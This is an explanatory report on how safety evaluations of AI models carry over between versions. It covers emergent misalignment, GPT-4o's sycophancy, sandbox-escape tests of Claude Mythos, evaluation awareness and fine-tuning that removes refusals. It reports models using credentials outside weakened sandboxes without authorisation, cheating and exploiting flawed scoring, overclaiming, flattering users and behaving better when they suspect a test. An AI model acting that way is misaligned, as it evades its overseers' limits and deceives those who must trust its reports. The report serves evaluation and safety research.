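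The same researchers then tried to undo the damage without more training, using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. They derived a pattern for honesty from the original model and applied it to the altered one. Honesty rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the variant of the method, above the original model's score. Misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Since the original model's pattern still worked in the altered model, the fine-tuning must have made the model less inclined to answer honestly, a change in propensity, without erasing the internal machinery for doing so.

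Tests of the earlier version may help predict such changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)", with much worse answers to some questions than to others. By examining a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The alignment scores usually changed significantly, but there were signs that they still correlated with the earlier model's.

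This would let an evaluator use the old model to choose the questions on which a new version is most likely to go wrong, and test those first. The old scores would still be a poor substitute for new ones. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a gentler way to do the same training, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

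How often this happens outside laboratories is uncertain. The researchers chose consistently bad material, whereas a company's data would mix good and bad examples. A company could still assemble similar data by accident, such as by training a coding assistant on old software full of security holes, or a financial assistant on messages from its most aggressive salespeople. Bowen and colleagues (2024), whom Fraser and colleagues cite, found that even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset could make a model less safe.

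### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update to GPT-4o changed the model's propensities in April 2025. OpenAI had already updated the model several times since its launch, mostly to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI released another such update to ChatGPT on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

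OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the model could get more reward by agreeing. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of this version had generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy, and the company gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them well.

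Safety frameworks do not count sycophancy as a dangerous capability, and nothing suggests that the update made GPT-4o better at anything hazardous. A rule about capability would have allowed the update, and by that rule's standard this would have been correct. The EU comparison might have allowed it too, since it covers only known differences and OpenAI had not measured sycophancy. The problem became apparent in three days of public use, after OpenAI's evaluations had failed to detect it.

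The case is also evidence that a small update can be reversed quickly. OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer that had published the weights could only have asked people to stop using them.

### Claude Mythos from 5 to 5.2

Propensity and capability moved in opposite directions across three of Anthropic's 2026 releases, which allows a closer comparison. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first pair on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

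Cyber ability rose between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that the model equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that version 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. Claude Opus 5.5, from another Anthropic model line, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off.

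That 8.3-point gap is substantial because there was little room left above 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 vulnerabilities, over two-fifths fewer than the roughly 342 that Opus 5.5 missed. Pogorelec also quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, who said that Mythos 5.2 had "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of 5.1 across their respective scans of the browser, even though earlier models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and the two scans were not a controlled experiment, but they compare consecutive versions on real software.

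METR (2026), an independent organisation, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement mainly on one AI research task and information from Anthropic, and it thought full automation of AI research unlikely. METR made these observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Even an outside test of a new version can therefore depend partly on assuming that findings from an earlier snapshot apply to the released model.

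Gains in biology were smaller. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5, but no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls the improvement modest and agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross its next biological threshold, but he doubts that a series of small comparisons would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

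While ability rose, the tendency to reach outside a sandbox fell sharply. An AI agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Anthropic tested its models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

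Anthropic's safety staff later described this kind of test more fully in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives models routine tasks and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help to finish them. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that Siren uses 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task may be presented as urgent, but the model is never asked to leave the sandbox or permitted to use anything outside it. The models run without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

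Siren has three categories of behaviour: reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 used something without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of tests, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the range was 0.6% to 1.6%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also reports this range. These rates are lower than the 39% and 3.1% from the November release, probably because the strictest Siren category excludes cases in which the model had some justification.

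| Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% | not given | 3.1% | Pogorelec |
| Used outside resources without reasonable authorisation (Siren) | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6–1.6%, a range shared with the Claude 5.5 models | 杨 |

The other Siren results suggest that the newer models could still find the way out. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they rarely went on to misuse what they found. Even dividing the highest rate of misuse by the lowest rate of reaching outside gives only about 1 case in 13. This is a large shift in propensity towards safety.

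Anthropic has not fully established what caused the improvement, but its researchers think examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning in environments with clear limits may have contributed. If so, the improvement came from post-training, the same cheap stage of development that made other models less safe in the experiments with insecure code and risky finance. DoNews also reports Anthropic's warning that rates from these artificial scenarios do not show how likely misuse is in real work.

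### When the newer model suspects a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring if the model has guessed that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for suspicion the model did not express. In an automated audit, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The essay's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or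 no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much it might matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the instructions also said the task was part of a test of behaviour.

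| Share of attempts in which the model cheated | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 57% | 34% |
| Instructions mention a test | 53% | 7% |

Mentioning the test barely affected the older version but made the newer one cheat far less. An evaluator who used only the second set-up, which mentions the test, would report that cheating had fallen to about an eighth of its former rate. It fell only to three-fifths in the first set-up, which is closer to real use because nobody announces a test there.

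The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and its author calls the results "very tentative". On a broader set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in the scoring system of a more ordinary programming task. It seemed to the author that Fable 5.2 overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and had improved mainly at avoiding obvious traps.

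Anthropic's sandbox results may contain some of the same effect, since Siren also consists of artificial temptations. But Mythos 5.2 and its contemporaries still reached outside the sandbox in at least a fifth of the scenarios. This is evidence against the effect explaining the whole improvement, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test might be expected to stay inside. The drop from 39% to 3.1% probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

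This creates a problem for carry-over even when two versions are equally skilled. If version 5.1 acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, but version 5.2 does not, the test indicates ordinary behaviour only for 5.1, and the two scores are not comparable. Evaluators could estimate the effect by running each version with and without signs that it is in a test, as peralice did, and publishing both rates.

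### One release, several directions

Treating any of these Mythos versions as equivalent to its predecessor would have caused different errors for different risks. An evaluator who applied Mythos 5's sandbox results to version 5.2 would have greatly overestimated its tendency to misuse outside resources. One who applied version 5.1's bug-finding results to version 5.2 would have underestimated its ability, perhaps by half. The overestimate would waste effort, while the underestimate could lead a company to choose safeguards that are too weak. This supports the EU's decision to compare versions one risk at a time.

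The safeguards changed as well. Fable's filters block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older, less capable model. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says that the new filters are just as robust, which is possible if they have stopped blocking harmless requests. But the fall in blocked requests doesn't show outside observers whether the filters have become more precise or more lenient. Finding out requires a new attempt to get past them.

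Anthropic carried some judgements forward. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 after new tests indicated that the new version remained below the next biological threshold. This is how carry-over should work, because the company first checked that the existing safeguards were still sufficient for the model's capability.

The opposite happened with alignment, where Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" for version 5.1. The system card attributes this to greater uncertainty after Anthropic learned of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence concerned how models had already behaved, so reusing the older rating would have been a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that the rating stayed at "low" for version 5.2, even though misuse in Siren had fallen by a factor of at least eight.

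### How large is a point release?

Sandbox tests and bug hunts are hard to compare across companies, so analysts often use general indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Six days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so OpenAI's point release gained about 5 points over GPT-6 Astra.

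Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain can be converted into time at that rate:

5 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months ≈ 4.3 months

GPT-6.2 Astra was thus ahead of GPT-6 Astra by about as much as the best models across all companies usually improve in four months. "Roughly tied" is not an exact score, so the true gain might be 4 or 6 points, equivalent to 3.4 or 5.1 months. That is a substantial step for a release that changed only the first decimal place of the version number, and it is most of the six months of improvement that Anthropic's former policy allowed between comprehensive assessments.

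We can't tell from the calculation what OpenAI changed. Companies choose their own version numbers, and can give a new base model a decimal or a lightly tuned one a whole number. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 an upgrade, but it also costs a fifth less to use than Mythos 5 and writes up to 30% faster than Mythos 5.1. Those differences might come from a new base model or from a cheaper way of running the old one. A point release is therefore good evidence of how much two named products can differ, but not of what fine-tuning alone can do. Researchers can study the effect of fine-tuning with experiments like those of Fraser and colleagues, which hold the starting weights fixed.

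Google's names give even less guidance. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded Gemini 4 Argon, but nothing in the names shows which is newer or how much they differ. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the company's general index. That index uses a different scale from Epoch AI's, so Epoch's figure of 14 points a year can't be used to convert the nine points into months. A rule that required new tests only when a company changed the main version number would have missed the whole gain.

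A general index is also the wrong tool for judging whether a model has become more dangerous. It averages over many skills, most of them harmless, so a rise might come entirely from mathematics. Gains within a single release can be uneven. With Mythos 5.2, vulnerability discovery at Mozilla roughly doubled, while biology results improved only modestly. A capability index also doesn't measure propensity, so it would not have shown the flattery in GPT-4o or the fall in sandbox misuse between Mythos 5 and 5.2.

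## Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but anyone who holds the weights can also remove them on purpose. The altered model then answers requests that the original declined, mostly using abilities the original already had. This affects whether test results carry over between versions, because refusals can hide abilities from a test. When a model declines a hazardous request in a test, evaluators learn how that version behaves but very little about what a copy without refusals could do.

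SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside evaluation, from June 2026, of two variants of the same OpenAI model: the version OpenAI intended to launch and a "railfree" variant with neither filters nor trained refusals. One task measured whether an AI agent could get past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The railfree variant did better than any model SecureBio had tested before, but an evaluator with access only to the launch version would not have seen this capability, because that version refused the task outright.

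Refusals can also leave a test without a result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The refusals are good evidence about the model's safeguards, but they leave its cyber ability unmeasured.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

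The most systematic public measurement of this effect comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. Measuring this directly would take a large set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be hazardous to publish. They estimated it from two safer measurements:

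effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazard-related knowledge test × rate of compliance with harmful requests

The safety gap is this figure for the model without safeguards, minus the same figure for the model as released.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone then removes its refusals, and compliance rises to 90% while accuracy stays the same, its effective dangerous capability rises eighteenfold to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The safety gap is the difference between the two values, 0.68.

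If the company's previous model had the same refusals but an accuracy of only 50%, its figures would be 0.025 with refusals and 0.45 without them. On a test of 200 harmful requests, the previous and new models would give about 5 and 8 useful answers with refusals, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 90 and 144 without them. A company that compared only the versions with refusals could reasonably conclude that the two models were equally safe, and it would miss nearly all of the increase in what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

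Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as likely to know the answer when it complies as when it refuses. This assumption matters less when compliance is high. With 80% accuracy and 90% compliance on the same questions, the share of requests that get a correct answer is between 70% and 80%, so an estimate of 72% is off by at most 8 percentage points. A more serious problem is that the two measurements use different questions, and a model that knows harmless facts about a subject may still be poor at answering dangerous questions about it.

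### Results for Llama and Qwen

Dombrowski and colleagues tested two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured accuracy with a public benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but correct answers indicate knowledge that could be misused. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 harmful requests with an AI model's help and had an automated judge decide whether each answer complied.

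The researchers removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on only 51 examples and by editing the weights without training. The table gives the fine-tuning results for biology in the Llama family, with the last two columns calculated from the study's published rates.

| Llama-3 size (weights) | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Safety gap |
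|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at any model size, so Meta's safety training had taught the models to refuse without removing their knowledge. A knowledge score from the original model therefore remains valid for the copy without refusals, but a compliance score from the original is almost useless for predicting how the copy will respond to harmful requests.

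The gap widened with scale, roughly doubling between the smallest and largest Llama models. It dipped at 70 billion weights because the released model of that size already complied with 18% of the biology requests. The earlier Llama 3.1 of the same size complied with 39%, and its gap was only 0.34, about the same as the smallest model's. A small gap can therefore mean that the released model already complied with harmful requests.

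Greater knowledge explains only part of the widening in the Llama family. Between the models with 1 billion and 405 billion weights, accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning rose by a factor of about 1.4, because the same 51 examples removed more of the larger model's refusals. The weight-editing technique separates these two causes better because it raised compliance to nearly the same level in both models tested, 98% in the 8-billion model and 99% in the 70-billion model. The increase in effective capability between them, from 0.73 to 0.81, therefore came almost entirely from knowledge.

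In the Qwen family, the gap widened mostly because the larger models refused more. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 75% of biology requests, and the original 72-billion-parameter model with 21%. Effective capability in the released versions therefore fell with size, from 0.50 to 0.18, even though accuracy rose from 67% to 84%. After fine-tuning, effective capability rose with size, from 0.53 to 0.77. Testing only the released versions would have made the largest model look much safer than the smallest, although it was more dangerous once fine-tuning removed its refusals.

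Fine-tuning on the 51 examples failed on the smallest Qwen, which became less accurate and less compliant. Dombrowski and colleagues report a single result for each combination of model and training data, and Fraser and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same fine-tuning can produce noticeably different models, so differences of a few points between sizes deserve little weight. The main effect is far larger, with compliance in the 405-billion-parameter Llama rising by 77 percentage points. Even 50 harmless examples raised it by 57 points, a much larger version of the accidental weakening that Fraser and colleagues measured in small models.

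Fine-tuning that removed refusals usually made the models worse at answering 100 harmless trivia questions, as rated by an AI judge. The smallest Llama's score fell from 80% to 58%, but the largest model's fell only from 97% to 92%, so the most knowledgeable models lost the least. The multiple-choice test did not detect the damage to the smaller models. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly caused almost no loss.

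### From Llama 2 to the open models of 2026

Researchers have known since 2023 that refusals are cheap to remove. That year, Gade and colleagues reported removing them from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, and Lermen and colleagues did the same with the 70-billion-parameter version for less than $200. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that refusals could be removed from both an open-weight model and a commercial one. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues added a way to compare models before and after refusals are removed, and evidence that their removal is a bigger problem in more capable models.

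Removal has since become common outside research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In 2023, obtaining an unguarded model took some technical skill, but today someone may only need to download a version that another person has already altered. Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and the paper notes that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had more than 3 million downloads a month.

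Evaluators who judge an open-weight model should therefore assume that compliance will eventually approach 100%. Effective dangerous capability then equals accuracy, regardless of how often the released version refuses. This would also make versions easier to compare, because the company could no longer offset a rise in knowledge with a higher refusal rate.

Some models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyber or biology tasks that SaferAI gave it and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability on such tasks. Its safety gap on those tasks would therefore be close to zero. The gap measures how much capability a developer's safeguards conceal, so it is useful only alongside the capability figures used to calculate it.

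### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can try to build safeguards that survive changes to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues find that these tamper-resistant safeguards are harder to remove, but that outside teams have defeated them with much less training than their inventors reported they could withstand. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome. A developer could then report how much effort its safeguards resisted in testing, which would be more useful for assessing later versions than a refusal rate measured on the unmodified model.

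Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. In the formula, refusals lower compliance while filtering lowers accuracy, so a filtered model is still less accurate on hazardous topics after someone removes its refusals. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge of topics related to biological risk. One filtering method used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

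The evidence for filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which it had little effect. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove whole scientific fields from the data, and it does not give a model lasting habits such as refusing harmful requests. In cybersecurity, it is unclear how to filter out knowledge of attacks without also removing what defenders need. A filtered model can still answer some hazardous questions if a user supplies a document that contains the answer, so access to outside sources may undo even a durable reduction in knowledge.

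Few developers report building tamper-resistant models or testing how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss had a report on the effects of adversarial fine-tuning. Some developers may do such work without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found a similar pattern when it compared eight companies in November 2025. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute listed none of those models as having tamper-resistant safeguards.

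### How much harm a knowledge test can predict

The safety gap is measured with multiple-choice questions, and answering these is very different from causing harm. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure is only a proxy, and say it may overestimate effective capability if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the benchmark. The measure also gives credit for guessing. With four choices per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, so if it complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.25.

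Correcting for guesses lowers the scores but widens the gap between smaller and larger models. If *a* is accuracy, the share of questions a model can answer without guessing is about (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75. This share is 43% for the smallest Llama and 80% for the largest, compared with uncorrected scores of 57% and 85%. The largest model's score is nearly twice the smallest's after correction, rather than about one and a half times.

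Trials with people give more direct and less alarming evidence. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, models with their filters off gave beginners no statistically significant advantage on the main tasks. SecureBio's specialists found that the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, but that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement was weak. Its record-setting method of evading DNA screening would also be inconvenient for a malicious person to use.

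These are good reasons not to read 0.68 as a 68% chance of harm. They are weaker reasons for judging a model without refusals by its guarded predecessor. The knowledge test may be a poor measure of danger, but the model scored nearly the same on it with and without refusals. SecureBio found the same pattern in a demanding multi-step task, where the guarded version would do nothing and the railfree version succeeded in most attempts. A better test would change the estimate of how dangerous both versions are when they comply, but the main difference between them would still be whether they comply.

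The results might also be too low. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski and colleagues note that they used small datasets and only two removal techniques, and that broader data might lead to different outcomes. The smaller fine-tuned models lost quality, which is one sign that the results are too low, because a more careful attempt might have kept more of their ability.

### Protections that exist only on the developer's servers

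The developer of a closed model can also put filters around it, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct weaknesses after discovering them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such defences. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it runs separate classifiers that make harmful help much harder to obtain. It also monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

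Testing the guarded version of a hosted model is therefore useful, since that is the version most people can reach. The protection varies between models, however. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model and its filters together refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, compared with more than 90% for the best systems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe requests. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least respond to such findings, which Z.ai can't do for copies of GLM-5.2 already on other people's computers.

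Users can change the weights of some hosted models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Researchers have removed refusals from closed models this way, and FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that models released in 2025 were still vulnerable. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for an older, smaller model, while OpenAI and Google offered it for several more recent ones. It listed safety protections for Anthropic's and Google's services, and the experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that OpenAI's has some too. A test result for a hosted model therefore applies only to a particular kind of access, and it no longer covers the risk if the company opens a fine-tuning service, publishes the weights or has them stolen.

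### Testing a version without refusals

Evaluators can avoid this source of error by testing a version that does not refuse, which developers often call "helpful-only". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) argues for testing each model with and without safeguards. Testing without them shows what a person could get if every safeguard failed, and testing with them shows how well they work.

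Bowen and colleagues' small demonstration used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and 39 dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with 10% to 15% of the requests but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Either test alone would therefore have made two of these models look similar. With so few requests, the exact compliance rates are uncertain, and they do not offer them as definitive assessments.

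Both a model's knowledge and its refusal rate matter when deciding how to release it. If 60% were the highest acceptable knowledge score, o1's strong refusals might justify offering it through a controlled service but not publishing its weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same refusal rate, might be safe even with open weights, because removing its refusals would expose less knowledge.

Several developers now say they test models without refusals, and Anthropic does so routinely. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of being able to run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its result is not evidence about ability. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in the same kind of test. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says the company also tested that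 model without safeguards.

| Developer and model | Did the published tests include a version without refusals? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, alongside the guarded version | Bowen and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, in tests by an outside evaluator | SecureBio |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | A "low-refusal" version, with no figure for how often it refused | Bowen and colleagues |
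| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes, alongside the guarded version | Anthropic |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear, and in cyber tests "without guardrails" the models still refused | Bowen and colleagues |
| Meta, Muse Spark Contemplating | Yes | Meta |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No, only the guarded version | Bowen and colleagues |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No, only a brief test of the guarded version | Bowen and colleagues |
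| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety tests reported | Bowen and colleagues |

The entries from Bowen and colleagues describe practice up to March 2025, which may have changed since. Later entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show testing without refusals. Outside evaluators have also gained some access. Bowen and colleagues found that independent organisations mostly tested guarded versions through the same interface as customers, whereas SecureBio was able to use the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

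Trials with human participants need unguarded versions for the same reason. If the model refuses, the trial can't show whether it could have helped. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one such trial among seven developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute found no comparable trial by Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

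A helpful-only version corrects for refusals but not for every other weakness in a test. Developers often train helpfulness and refusals together, so they may have no earlier version without refusals and need extra training to make one. If that training damages the model, as it did the smaller Llamas, the test will underestimate its ability. A supposedly unguarded version may also keep some of its refusals, as happened in the Llama 3.1 cyber tests. Evaluators can check for both problems by reporting how often the helpful-only version still refuses and whether it matches the released version on harmless tasks. A helpful-only version is also worth stealing, so the company has to protect it closely.

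Even after a sound test of a model without safeguards, a company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. When Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. But it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards added and people using the model through a chat window in Meta AI. That rating covers the model, its safeguards and that form of access together. If Meta published the weights, only the finding from the test without safeguards would still apply.

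## Further training that raises dangerous capability

Removing a model's refusals exposes what it can already do. Someone who holds the weights could also train the model in a dangerous field, much as a company might train one in tax law. If such training added a lot of ability, even a test of the original model with its refusals removed would be poor evidence of what the retrained copies can do.

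The best public evidence suggests that the dangerous capability added by further training can be modest. This evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI tried to make one of its models as dangerous as possible before publishing the model's weights in August 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI was preparing to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their reason was that developers of open-weight models had often estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, when a determined attacker would alter that version first. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's framework also tracks, because the model was far below the "High" threshold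 there and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to raise it that far.

For biology, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They did not release the altered models.

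Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a skilled team with strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement-learning methods to simulate such an attack.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology they also used three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model card's figures may differ slightly because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final copy of the model.

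| Test | gpt-oss after the further training | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%, from 0% before | Lower | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
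| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower | Higher, as it was before the training |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly higher than before, within the margin of error | 3 points lower | Not compared |
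| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0%, as before | Equal, at 0% | Not compared |

The rise from 0% to above the expert baseline overstates the gain in capability, because the released model scored zero by refusing to answer the questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and less to teaching the model more biology. Even after training aimed specifically at laboratory procedures, the model was worse than the experts at finding errors in them.

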